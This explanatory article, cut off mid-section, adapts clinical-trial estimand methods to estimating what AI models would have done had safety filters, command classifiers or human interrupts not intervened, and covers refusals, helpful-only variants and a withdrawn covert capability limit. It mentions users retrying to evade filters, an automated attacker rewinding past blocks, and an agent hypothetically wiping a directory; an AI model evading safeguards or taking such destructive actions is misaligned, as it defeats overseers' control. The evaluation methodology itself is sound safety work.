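# Estimating what a deployed AI system would have done without an intervention

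## What is missing from the record once a safeguard has stepped in?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards. A filter can block a request or an answer, a permission check can stop an agent (a model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands), and a person who is watching can interrupt. Each of these is an *intervention*, which means anything outside the system's own course of action that stops, replaces or alters it. After an intervention, the log contains what the system did up to that point and whatever the safeguard put in place of the rest, but not what the system would have done by itself. Evaluators often need this missing information, because a model's behaviour behind a filter is a poor guide to its behaviour when the filter fails or somebody gets around it. Most of the methods for estimating it come from clinical trials, where statisticians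 have argued over a very similar gap in their records.

In June 2026, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues typed 500 common health questions into Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just released (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). When they asked "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?", a notice appeared before any answer text. A safety classifier, a smaller automated system that screens for dangerous content, had flagged the question, and the service passed it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answered the same question about *high* blood pressure in full.

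Fable 5 would almost certainly have answered the question about low blood pressure with an ordinary paragraph, like one on any health website. This is a guess based on the look of the question and the answer to a neighbouring question. The researchers did not record Opus 4.8's answer either, so their data on this question show little beyond the fact that the classifier fired. Such guesses are less reliable when more is at stake than in a question about blue lips. For requests about growing a live pathogen for a vaccine, for example, a filter that works will leave few unfiltered answers to use for comparison.

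The blue-lips question might well get through now. Anthropic deliberately set the filter at launch to block almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update that August cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in the company's testing. The update changes later logs, but the June log still lacks the response the original model would have given.

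### Where the safeguard sits

How much is missing depends on the point at which the safeguard acts.

An input filter acts before the model has produced anything. Google's *Process blocked responses*, a developer documentation page for its Gemini models, describes a response in which one field explains why the filter blocked the prompt and the field that normally holds candidate answers is unset. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a sample record with 412 tokens (word fragments) of input, zero tokens of output, an empty content list, and the label "cyber" for the policy area that triggered the classifier. Some records lack even the label. If the block came before the model began to write, even full access to the company's servers would not reveal an answer, because none was produced.

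(Anthropic's records mark all such blocks with the word "refusal", although the model itself has refused nothing. Whether a model's own refusal should count as an intervention is a separate question.)

A filter on the output leaves more of a record than one on the input, at least in principle, because the model has written all or part of an answer before the filter withholds it from the user. On Google's cloud platform, the reply then contains a candidate with no content and a reason for stopping. In the company's separate Gemini interface, the call fails, and Google's *Safety settings* states that blocked content is not returned. The company could store the answer and have someone grade it, but an outside researcher sees about as much as with an input filter.

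Often only the beginning of the answer exists. When Anthropic's classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the developer has already received the opening, which Anthropic advises discarding as incomplete. That is sensible advice for someone who wants a usable answer, but the fragment is the best evidence of what the model was about to write. If the developer requested the answer in one piece and set up a second model to take over, the reply omits the fragment, so the block appears to have happened before any output. The main remaining trace is the count of output tokens in the billing data.

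The same label can cover both kinds of gap. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, put medical exam questions to Fable 5 through its API and logged the responses. On MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 specialist board questions, 305 attempts ended in a refusal. In 266 of them the text was empty, which is consistent with a block before generation. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning but were still blocked. A grader could perhaps infer where some of those 39 answers were heading, but has no text to work from in the other 266.

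The same study shows how much the record depends on the route a request takes. All 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues logged, across eight benchmarks, named Fable 5 as the responding model. Opus 4.8 never took over, although it did for Adiniaev and colleagues. The likely reason is that developers who use the programming interface have to configure the switch, which is automatic in Anthropic's apps, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The same safeguard can therefore leave a second model's answer in one log and an empty reply in another.

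When a safeguard blocks an agent's action, the log shows what the agent tried to do but not what would have followed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier can review each tool call (each command the model wants to run) before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives the mass deletion of files as an example of what the classifier looks for. Suppose it blocks a command that would have wiped a directory. The log contains the exact command, but the directory may have been empty, or the model might have noticed its mistake and restored a backup. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. That is good behaviour, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done if the command had run.

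Whether these gaps matter depends on what the evaluator is counting. The log fully records the first attempt at a destructive command in each run, but it doesn't show how many files the agent would have destroyed or everything it would have attempted over an afternoon.

### A patient on insulin

Medical statisticians meet the same gap when a trial allows rescue medication, an extra drug for patients whose assigned treatment is not doing enough. *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2021) uses a real trial as its example. Patients with type 2 diabetes who were already taking metformin also received dapagliflozin, dapagliflozin with saxagliptin, or glimepiride. Doctors followed them for 52 weeks, measuring fasting glucose and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the previous two or three months. *Dealing with multiple intercurrent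 events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2025) uses the same trial and gives the rule for rescue. The protocol set thresholds for glucose at the earlier visits and for HbA1c at the last two, and patients who exceeded them became candidates for insulin.

Suppose a patient in the glimepiride group crosses the threshold at week 20 and starts insulin. At week 52 the patient's HbA1c is 7.1%, but that result reflects both glimepiride and insulin, and the trial was about glimepiride. Without insulin it might have been 9%. Nobody will ever measure that value, and withholding insulin to measure it would be unethical. Averaging across patients doesn't remove the problem. If more patients on the weaker drug need insulin, the insulin improves that group's average more, and the two drugs look more alike than they are.

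Trial statisticians call the start of insulin an *intercurrent event*. ICH, an international council that harmonises the technical requirements for new medicines, gives the standard definition in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). An intercurrent event happens after treatment has started and affects either the interpretation of the measurements or their existence. For example, starting insulin changes what a patient's HbA1c value means, and death leaves no value to measure. A flagged interaction, meaning one in which an automatic safeguard fires, can have either effect. If Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place, the meaning of the answer changes, and if the reply comes back empty, there is no answer.

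*Pre-event data* are what the trial or the log recorded before the event, and *post-event data* are what it recorded afterwards. The post-event data differ somewhat between the two settings. A patient on insulin may still be taking glimepiride, in which case the final blood test still partly reflects that drug, but a stock refusal message contains no information about the model behind the filter.

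### Notation for both settings

Four letters can describe both cases. The notation follows Bartlett and Daniel (2025), *The role of post intercurrent event data*, which further divides L into L₀, recorded before treatment starts, and L₁, recorded after treatment starts but before the event.

| Symbol | Diabetes trial | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | The treatment that a patient receives at random | The model version |
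| L | Covariates: glucose and other features on record before the decision about insulin | Covariates: topic of the request, earlier turns and other features on record before the safeguard acts |
| R | 1 if the patient starts insulin, 0 if not | 1 if the safeguard intervenes, 0 if not |
| Y | HbA1c at the end | The outcome, for example 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one |

The covariates matter because they may affect both R and Y. High glucose at an early visit makes insulin more likely and also predicts a high HbA1c at the end. Similarly, a question about viruses is more likely to set off the filter and may also be more likely to draw a harmful answer.

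The *potential outcome* $Y^{a,r}$ is the value Y would take for a given case if A were a and R were r, whatever their actual values. Each patient has one potential outcome for every combination of treatment and insulin, and we observe at most one of them in the trial. For a patient in treatment group a who never started insulin, the recorded Y is $Y^{a,0}$. For a patient who did start it, $Y^{a,0}$ is missing. Bartlett and Daniel show that statisticians can treat it like any other missing value and fill it in using data from other patients, under assumptions that need their own discussion. The answer Fable 5 would have given about low blood pressure is also a missing $Y^{a,0}$.

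An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, fixed before anyone chooses a method. Trials nearly always want a comparison between two arms. Writing E for the average over the whole population, the effect of treatment 1 against treatment 0 in a world without insulin is

$$E(Y^{1,0}) - E(Y^{0,0}).$$

Since it refers to a world in which somebody has prevented the event, it is a *hypothetical estimand*.

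An AI evaluator may also want such a contrast when a new model version replaces an old one. Often, though, the question is how frequently one model would give harmful answers with the filter off. Then A is constant and can drop out of the notation, and the estimand is a single average, $E(Y^{r=0})$. The trial framework allows for this. ICH extends its principles to single-arm trials, and *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Fang and Jin, 2025) first defines the average under one course of treatment, then takes the difference between two courses.

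However, a single model's rate is more sensitive to errors in the filled-in values than a difference between two groups is. Suppose a method fills in every missing HbA1c value half a point too low, and equal shares of both groups took insulin. The error is the same in each group, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. A similar error would remain in one model's rate because there is no second group to subtract.

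### Five strategies, five questions

ICH lists five strategies for dealing with an intercurrent event. Each strategy defines the question a study is meant to answer, not how to calculate the answer. One study may use different strategies for different events.

Under the *treatment policy* strategy, the analyst uses the final HbA1c as measured, whether or not the patient received insulin. The AI counterpart is the rate of harmful answers that users actually receive while the filter is running. Stock refusals and replacement models' answers both count as the system's answers. Estimating this rate therefore requires data from after the filter intervenes. Adiniaev and colleagues have no record of what Opus 4.8 answered after Fable 5 handed a question over, so they report how often handovers occurred but not how often users ended up without an answer.

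The *hypothetical* strategy targets $Y^{a,0}$, the value without the event. For a model, this is the harm rate with the filter off. Olarte Parra and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency recommends this strategy for rescue medication in diabetes trials. Other bodies are more cautious. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's institute for assessing health care keeps to the treatment policy strategy wherever outcomes after the event exist, while its counterpart for England and Wales accepts that departures from that strategy can be useful. ICH wants the imagined scenario spelled out, since "without the event" can mean several things.

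Another option is to make the event part of the outcome, which ICH calls the *composite variable* strategy. A patient who stops a drug because of its toxicity counts as a treatment failure, so there is no need to estimate what the later measurements would have been. Okonkwo and colleagues compute their raw scores this way, counting a refusal as a wrong answer. Fable 5 scores 79.7% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That score is fair for a clinic that would have to use the model with its filter attached, but it is nearly useless as a measure of the model's medical knowledge, because 222 of the questions ended in a refusal.

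The *while on treatment* strategy considers only what happens before the event. For patients with a terminal illness who take a drug purely for their symptoms, the analyst looks at the symptoms up to death. For an agent, the analyst would look at its conduct up to the first block and ignore the rest. A version that triggers the classifier at step 3 has had far less opportunity to do damage than one that runs to step 300, so a simple count of harmful actions would make the version blocked sooner look better than it should. ICH therefore recommends also reporting the time to the event.

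The last strategy, *principal stratum*, narrows the population, for instance to patients who would not need insulin on either of two drugs. Researchers running a trial can't identify these patients, since each patient takes only one of the drugs. In AI evaluation, the corresponding group is the set of requests that would get past the safeguards whichever of two models was answering, and an evaluator can identify it by sending each request to both models.

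ICH warns against comparing the cases that in fact escaped the event in one arm with those that escaped it in the other, because they may be different sorts of cases. Okonkwo and colleagues make a similar comparison. They compare Fable 5's score of 96.6% on the MedQA questions it answered with the other models' scores of 94.3% to 96.0% on all the questions, including those Fable 5 did not answer. Scoring every model on the 1,051 questions Fable 5 answered would be fairer and would take little extra work, and the margins are small enough that it could change the ranking.

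The choice of strategy determines which data an evaluator has to keep. To estimate what happens with the safeguard in place, the evaluator needs a log that includes what happened after it fired. The evaluator might be able to estimate what would happen without the safeguard using only data from before it fired and the outcomes of unflagged interactions. In clinical trials, ICH calls values recorded after additional medication "not directly relevant" to the hypothetical question, because they also reflect the additional medication.

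The word "directly" leaves room for indirect uses of post-event values. Olarte Parra and colleagues showed in 2021 that an analysis can use these values to estimate a hypothetical estimand. The hope is that data from patients on insulin still help show how, say, early glucose relates to final HbA1c, and that the relation also holds for patients without insulin. Bartlett and Daniel, two of the three researchers behind that result, later examined the drawbacks and generally advised against using such values.

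### Twenty thousand conversations

An invented example helps distinguish these quantities. A model handles 20,000 conversations. Before the filter acts, a simple rule sorts them by topic into 10,000 low-risk and 10,000 high-risk ones. The filter flags 500 of the low-risk conversations and 8,000 of the high-risk ones, and every flagged conversation gets the same fixed refusal. Graders then read all the unflagged answers and count the harmful ones.

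| Risk group (L) | Conversations | Flagged (R = 1) | Unflagged (R = 0) | Harmful answers among the unflagged | Harmful answers among the flagged, had the filter been off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 95 | ? |
| High | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 | ? |
| Total | 20,000 | 8,500 | 11,500 | 495 | ? |

Here L is the risk group and Y is 1 for a harmful answer. The potential outcome $Y^{r=0}$ is recorded for the 11,500 unflagged conversations and missing for the other 8,500. Those 8,500 are far from a random sample of the traffic, since 8,000 of them come from the high-risk group. After the flag, each of them contains only the same harmless message. This is enough for an evaluator to work out how many harmful answers reached users, but it doesn't help fill in the missing values of $Y^{r=0}$.

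## Which "without the intervention" is meant?

The notation $Y^{r=0}$ does not specify what happens in place of the intervention. In ICH's examples from trials, one hypothetical scenario is that doctors have no additional medication to give, while a very different one is that patients have other intercurrent events instead. "Without the intervention" is at least as ambiguous for an AI system, where the intervention may be a filter, a person or a tendency of the model itself.

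### A filter with an off switch

A filter is the easiest case because it is separate software that the company running it can turn off. Anthropic has done roughly this with Mythos 5, which the June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the pair, gives scores of 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, the scores were 80.3 and 80. Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable 5's safeguards, which pass some of the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. For these tests, the company could measure the outcome without the filter.

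These versions lack filters only "in some areas". The version for security partners lacks the cybersecurity filter. The version Anthropic planned for biologists lacks the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the cybersecurity one. A request to debug the software of a DNA synthesiser might set off either kind of filter, so it could still be blocked with one turned off. Even with every filter off, the model might refuse. An evaluator therefore has to specify which component is off and what happens to the rest.

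### A person who stops the run

Suppose an engineer is watching a coding agent and stops it at step 40, just as it starts to rewrite a configuration file. "Without the interrupt" could mean that the engineer hesitates and steps in at step 42, or that the engineer is away and the agent runs to the end. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent does unsupervised needs the second scenario. But if the engineer had been answering the agent's questions since step 1, the engineer's absence would have changed the first 39 steps too, so the record of those steps is not a reliable starting point.

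Other safeguards add a further complication, which Olarte Parra and colleagues (2025) work through for clinical trials. Patients in a trial may start rescue medication or stop taking their assigned drug, or both. Suppose a statistician wants to know the result if nobody had received rescue medication, but accepts stopping the drug as a normal part of treatment. Without rescue, more patients would probably stop, because their drug wasn't working. The question could mean letting them stop, or it could mean removing rescue while keeping each patient's decision about stopping as it would have been with rescue available. The researchers call the second version a "cross-world" estimand and point out that nobody could design even a hypothetical trial for it, because each patient would have to go without rescue and also behave as if it had been available. The two versions are the same if rescue has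 no influence on stopping.

An evaluator can make the same mistake with the coding agent. After the engineer stops the run at step 40, the automatic classifier that reviews commands has nothing left to block. If the engineer had not stopped the run, the agent might have tried to delete a directory at step 55, and the classifier might have blocked it. If the evaluator removes the engineer but keeps the classifier's actual record, with no blocks after step 40, the deletion succeeds in the estimate, which then includes damage that the deployed system might have prevented.

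### When the model itself declines

When a model writes "I can't help with that", there has been no outside intervention. Training produced the refusal along with the rest of the model's behaviour. If an evaluator wants to know how often the deployed model gives harmful answers, a refusal is an observed outcome, Y = 0, and no data are missing.

Sometimes, however, evaluators want to know what a refusal conceals, such as dangerous knowledge or a bias. They can't switch off the refusal without changing the model, so the answer they get may depend on which change they make.

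For some of its tests of Mythos 5 on biological and chemical weapons, including those in which experts probed the model for dangerous help, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed. It did not directly compare that version's performance with the final model's, though it expected the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, the helpful-only version still showed some tendency to consider refusing or to underperform. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is plausible for a rough estimate of capability, but the helpful-only version would be a weak basis for estimating how often the released model would have given a harmful answer.

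Other researchers have tried to elicit the answers that models withheld by refusing. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, November 2026) describes this as an intervention on the model rather than on the evaluation. The paper examines how refusals affect a bias audit, without intervening on the models.

The researchers gave three small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. For one dataset, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. For the other, they asked what to do in cases such as a request for housing assistance. Each dataset contained 360 responses, 60 for every combination of model and nationality. Auditors often discard refusals before scoring the answers, and doing so here removed 154 confirmed refusals, all from Llama 3.1.

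| Prompts about | Llama's refusals, North Korean (of 60) | Llama's refusals, American (of 60) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 | 20 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 58 | 33 | 1.76 |

An audit of only the surviving answers misses this difference. So Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and scored them with seven instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models as judges.

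Including refusals mostly made the comparison worse. On the prompts about feelings, the average bias score from Bias-Lexicon, a word list, had been 2.16 times as high for answers about North Koreans as for answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95. It fell from 2.38 to 2.03 with the Llama judge and from 4.96 to 3.78 with the Mistral judge. A polite refusal scores low on such measures, so including refusals makes the group that the model refuses more often look less subject to bias. Two other judges flagged most responses of any kind, and the toxicity classifier flagged no refusals.

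The second word list, HurtLex, appeared to detect the disparity only because it contains the word "can". The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal counted as hurtful language, and the ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18 when refusals were included. When the researchers deleted that entry, the ratio with refusals included dropped to 0.77.

Dropping the refusals limits the comparison to the cases Llama answered, and scoring them measures how polite the refusals are. Neither method estimates what Llama would have written about the North Koreans it declined to discuss. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias among completed answers. This seems right because it treats a refusal as something the model did and doesn't require estimating an answer it never gave.

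The study can't show how common the problem is because all the refusals came from one model with 8 billion parameters. Prompts about North Korea may also set off refusals because of sanctions rather than prejudice. The original search pattern missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Without a correction, the count in the dataset about actions would have been 71 instead of 91, and the ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

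### Would anybody withhold the insulin?

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues argue in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (October 2026) that parts of the hypothetical strategy are misconceived even for patients. They prefer to start by describing a "target trial", the randomised trial that would answer the question, including what doctors would do for each patient over time. For example, the plan might be to start the diabetes drug semaglutide, adjust the dose every three months, and stop or switch if the patient has serious side effects or the drug doesn't work. A participant who quits because he dislikes his doctor has departed from this plan, but one who quits because of serious side effects has followed it, so there is no need to estimate what would have happened if he had stayed on the drug.

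Hernán and colleagues object to the strategy "nobody gets rescue medication" because it is irrelevant to real decisions, since nobody deprives patients of an available rescue drug, and because researchers generally cannot estimate its effect validly under reasonable assumptions. They accept hypothetical strategies that doctors could carry out, especially for estimating the *per-protocol effect*, which compares outcomes if everybody had followed a realistic protocol. Estimating this effect requires adjusting for the changing features of patients that influence both whether they keep to the protocol and how they fare. Hernán and colleagues worry that analysts will declare a "hypothetical strategy" without realising that they need this adjustment.

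The case for the strategy starts with ICH's point that researchers must sometimes make additional medication available for ethical reasons, and that the treatment's effect without it may still be of interest. Insulin is in the trial for that reason, but the duty to provide it doesn't determine which question about the drug is worth asking. If insulin hides most of the difference between two drugs, a regulator who sees only the combined result may fail to notice that one of them is weak. The effect without insulin can therefore inform a real decision, whether to approve the drug, even if no doctor would ever prescribe the imagined regime.

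*The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) had already answered earlier critics from the same school. It calls the ICH framework a positive step and argues that the framework relies on concepts from causal inference, though ICH doesn't refer to them explicitly. Bartlett and Daniel treat the outcome without rescue as identifiable from trial data under stated assumptions.

Vansteelandt and Van Lancker (2024), in *Chasing Shadows*, take a position between the two camps. They think a hypothetical estimand is well justified when it matches the advice that patients will receive. If doctors are going to tell patients to keep taking a drug despite side effects, then "everybody kept taking it" is the right scenario, however hard it is to estimate. If patients who do badly will get a rescue drug, Vansteelandt and Van Lancker would rather evaluate the whole sequence of the first drug followed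 by rescue under stated conditions.

They are also more specific about when estimation fails. If a rule in the protocol almost completely determines who leaves the treatment, there are no comparable patients who stayed on it. This makes part of Hernán and colleagues' objection a matter of degree. In the diabetes trial, the analyst can use any candidates for insulin who went without it as a comparison. If every candidate took insulin, the analyst has to extrapolate from patients whose glucose never got that high.

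The objection that the question is irrelevant has little force when the intervention is an AI filter. A company deciding whether to loosen a filter, or a regulator assessing what a leak of the model would expose, needs to know what the model does with the filter off. The target trial is also easy to describe, since it would randomly assign each request to the model with or without its filter. The evaluator can keep the unfiltered answers away from users, whereas withholding insulin from a patient would harm the patient. But turning the filter off doesn't add unfiltered answers to a log that the company has already recorded with the filter on.

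A refusal does much worse on this test, because "the same model without its tendency to refuse" does not pick out any one system. A helpful-only version is a real system that an evaluator can ask clear questions about, but the answers describe only that version. For a human interrupt, the result depends on how the scenario is worded. A scenario in which the agent was left unattended is realistic, because people do leave agents to work that way. A scenario in which an attentive engineer sees the danger and does nothing, for no reason, is closer to the world without rescue medication.

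### This week's traffic or next year's

Turning off a filter also changes what people ask. Suppose a company switches its filter off for one afternoon and tells nobody. The same users send the same first requests, and the difference in outcomes is the short-run effect. If the company instead announces that the filter is gone for good, people who had given up on the model come back, developers build products that the filter had made impossible, and some people with bad intentions turn up. The long-run effect includes the results of these changes.

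The gap between the two can be large even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose the unfiltered model gives a harmful answer to 10% of high-risk requests and to no others. If high-risk requests make up 5% of traffic, the overall rate of harmful answers is 0.5%. If the news brings in enough new users to raise that share to 15%, the rate triples to 1.5%. Logs from the filtered period might support an estimate of the 0.5% rate, but they contain no information about the users the news would bring in.

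The filter has also shaped the existing logs. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it expected malicious users to be motivated to get around the safeguards. In one of its internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. Real users who behave like this fill a log with repeated attempts, many of which they would not have made if the first had succeeded. Counting each blocked attempt separately would overstate how many harmful answers the filter prevented. The filter also moves some people out of the log. Anthropic planned to let security organisations apply for Mythos 5, and those that are accepted no longer need to ask Fable 5 their hardest questions.

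Medicine has a milder form of the same problem. Vansteelandt and Van Lancker note that telling patients what a drug does for people who can tolerate it may influence who keeps taking it, so that the group in the trial no longer resembles the one in practice. Some users of AI systems search hard for ways around a filter, which patients don't usually do with their doctor's rescue protocol.

Evidence about the long run has to come from changes that users could react to. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, anyone with access to the traffic could have compared requests from the weeks before and after. That comparison would be rough, because a new model attracts different users in its third month than in its first week.

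### Safeguards that users cannot see

In the cases so far, the evaluator knew where the intervention had been applied, but this was not true of every safeguard in Fable 5 when it launched on June 9, 2026. The original system card described hidden limits on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model. Anthropic has since removed the passage, but Willison (2026) quoted it on a blog about software and AI the day after the launch. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They would make the model less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal signals while it runs) or fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,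 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on June 10 that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits. Its system card describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". According to the card's June 11 changelog, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, in line with Fable 5's other safeguards.

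For an outside analyst, a hidden intervention is worse than a blocked answer because it leaves an ordinary-looking answer instead of an obvious gap, and the analyst records that answer with R = 0. Suppose a researcher tests Fable 5 on 1,000 chip design tasks, and the safeguard quietly weakens the model on 600 of them. The model solves 80% of the tasks when left alone and 30% when weakened. The researcher sees 320 + 180 = 500 successes and reports that the model, with no intervention, solves half the tasks. More data of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number. Comparing the affected cases with the unaffected ones isn't possible either, since the log doesn't show which are which.

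If the limits touched 0.03% of requests, they could shift the rate of harmful answers across all traffic by at most 0.03 percentage points. But the limits fell on a narrow set of topics and organisations, so a study of those topics could have been badly wrong. Anthropic also reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures as a side effect, and an analyst who read those transcripts without knowing about the safeguard might have blamed the model.

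Anthropic hid the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust before release, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). An invisible safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Hiding the limits also matters for the long-run question, because users who don't know about a safeguard have less reason to change their requests, and the traffic should stay closer to what it would have been without it. Anthropic could see where the limits applied, so it was well placed to study their effect, while everyone else was working from mislabelled data. With the visible version, outside analysts can log R again, because the programming interface returns a reason when it blocks a request, but users also have something to work around.

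## How can the missing behaviour be estimated from earlier data alone?

The invented log of 20,000 conversations contains 495 harmful answers, all from conversations that the filter let through. Dividing 495 by 20,000 gives 2.5%, the rate of harmful answers that users experienced with the filter running. This rate includes all 8,500 flagged conversations as harmless because the refusals were harmless, so a stricter filter would lower it even if the model stayed the same.

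Dropping the flagged conversations does not fix the estimate, because the remaining ones are disproportionately low-risk. Dividing 495 by the remaining 11,500 gives 4.3%, but 83% of those conversations are low-risk, compared with half of all traffic. The equivalent mistake in a trial is to compare only the patients who never needed rescue. Olarte Parra and colleagues tried this in 2021 on 10,000 simulated trials of 500 patients each, where they knew the right answer. It gave biased averages for both treatment groups and a biased difference between them.

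It works better to stay within each risk group. Among unflagged low-risk conversations, 95 of 9,500 answers were harmful, or 1%. Among unflagged high-risk ones, 400 of 2,000 were, or 20%. Each group makes up half of the traffic, so the estimate for the model with its filter off is (1% + 20%)/2 = 10.5%. Statisticians call this *standardisation*. In the notation of the earlier sections,

$$E(Y^{r=0}) = \sum_l E(Y \mid R=0, L=l)\,P(L=l).$$

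The calculation uses the covariates of every conversation and the outcomes of the unflagged ones, but nothing that happened after a flag. The estimated rate is about four times the rate users experienced, and nearly all of the difference comes from 8,000 answers that nobody has seen. The estimate's credibility depends on three assumptions.

### What the 10.5% takes for granted

*Consistency* means that a case that did not have the event has the same outcome it would have had in a world without the event, so if R = 0, then $Y = Y^{r=0}$. In the diabetes trial, a patient who finished without insulin must have the same HbA1c they would have had in a trial that never offered insulin. Bartlett (2022), in *Hypothetical estimands*, a talk to statisticians, argues that nobody can defend this assumption convincingly without saying how the event would be prevented. He compares the problem to asking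 how obesity affects mortality, where the answer depends on how people change their weight.

For a filter, consistency means that any answer that got through is the same one the model would have written with the filter off. This is plausible for a separate classifier that only reads and blocks, but it was false for Fable 5's original hidden limits.

The usual definition of a potential outcome also assumes no *interference*, meaning that one case's outcome doesn't depend on what happens to another (Hernán and Robins, 2020, *Causal Inference*). For example, one patient's insulin doesn't change another patient's blood sugar. Conversations are less independent, since many repeated attempts happen only because an earlier request was refused. Treating all of a user's conversations as one case would remove much of this problem.

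*Conditional exchangeability* means that, among cases with the same covariates, those that had the event would have fared the same on average without it as those that escaped it. Bartlett and Daniel write it as

$$R \perp\!\!\!\perp Y^{a,r} \mid A, L,$$

where the symbol in the middle means "is independent of". To make it hold, the analyst has to record and adjust for everything that influences both the event and the outcome. The diabetes trial's original analysis adjusted for HbA1c but not for fasting glucose, although the rule for insulin used both. Olarte Parra, Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating hypothetical estimands with causal inference and missing data estimators*, reanalysed the trial and thought that this probably broke the assumption, although the damage may be small because the two measurements are closely related.

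The 10.5% estimate for the invented log depends on the assumption that the 8,000 flagged high-risk conversations would have produced harmful answers at the same 20% rate as the 2,000 unflagged ones. That would be true if the filter had flagged high-risk conversations at random. But a real classifier uses the whole request and may well flag the conversations most likely to produce harmful answers, in which case the estimate is too low.

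*Positivity* means that every kind of case has some chance of escaping the event:

$$P(R=0 \mid A=a, L=l) > 0$$

for every combination of covariates that occurs. At each level of glucose, some patients must have gone without insulin. In the log, 20% of high-risk conversations got through, which is enough. Only this side of the condition matters. If the filter never fires on recipes, the analyst loses nothing, because every answer about recipes is on record.

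The last two assumptions can conflict, as the diabetes trial shows. When a patient's glucose exceeded the threshold at a scheduled visit, the protocol called for an extra visit and a second measurement, and the patient started insulin if that measurement was also too high. Adjusting for the second measurement accounts very well for why patients received insulin, but it may leave no untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Olarte Parra and colleagues left the second measurement out. They accepted some risk to exchangeability, hoping that HbA1c would make up for most of the lost information, and they were reassured about positivity after plotting the scheduled measurements against the threshold. An AI evaluator faces the same choice when deciding whether to adjust for the classifier's risk score.

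### Filling in, predicting and weighting

With two risk groups, an analyst can standardise by hand. A real log has many more covariates, some continuous, and most combinations of values occur once or never, so the analyst needs a model to generalise from each case to similar ones. There are three common ways to use such a model without using any outcomes recorded after the event.

*Imputation* fills the gaps. The analyst takes the cases with R = 0 and fits a model $g(A, L)$ for the average outcome given the treatment and covariates. For HbA1c this might be a linear regression,

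$$g(A, L) = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_L L.$$

Every case without the event keeps its recorded outcome, and every case with the event gets the model's prediction. With $n_a$ for the number of cases in treatment group a, the estimated average without the event is

$$\hat E_{\text{imp}}(Y^{a,0}) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}\left\{(1-R_i)\,Y_i + R_i\, g(a, L_i)\right\}.$$

Trial statisticians usually fill each gap many times with random draws around the prediction, so that the standard error reflects the uncertainty in the filled-in values. Olarte Parra and colleagues, for example, made 100 completed copies of the diabetes data. With enough copies, the estimate is practically the same as if each gap had been filled once with the prediction.

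The *G-formula*, in the version that ignores later outcomes, starts from the same fitted model but uses its predictions for everybody, including the cases whose outcomes are on record:

$$\hat E_{\text{G}}(Y^{a,0}) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} g(a, L_i).$$

*Inverse probability weighting* does without a model of the outcome. It needs a model of the event instead, one that gives each case's probability of escaping, $\pi_i = P(R=0 \mid A_i, L_i)$. The analyst keeps only the cases that did escape and gives each a weight of $1/\pi_i$, so that a case with a one-in-five chance of escaping stands for itself and four others that didn't:

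$$\hat E_{\text{w}}(Y^{a,0}) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a,\,R_i=0} Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a,\,R_i=0} 1/\pi_i}.$$

Applied to the invented log, with the risk group as the only covariate, the methods count the harmful answers as follows.

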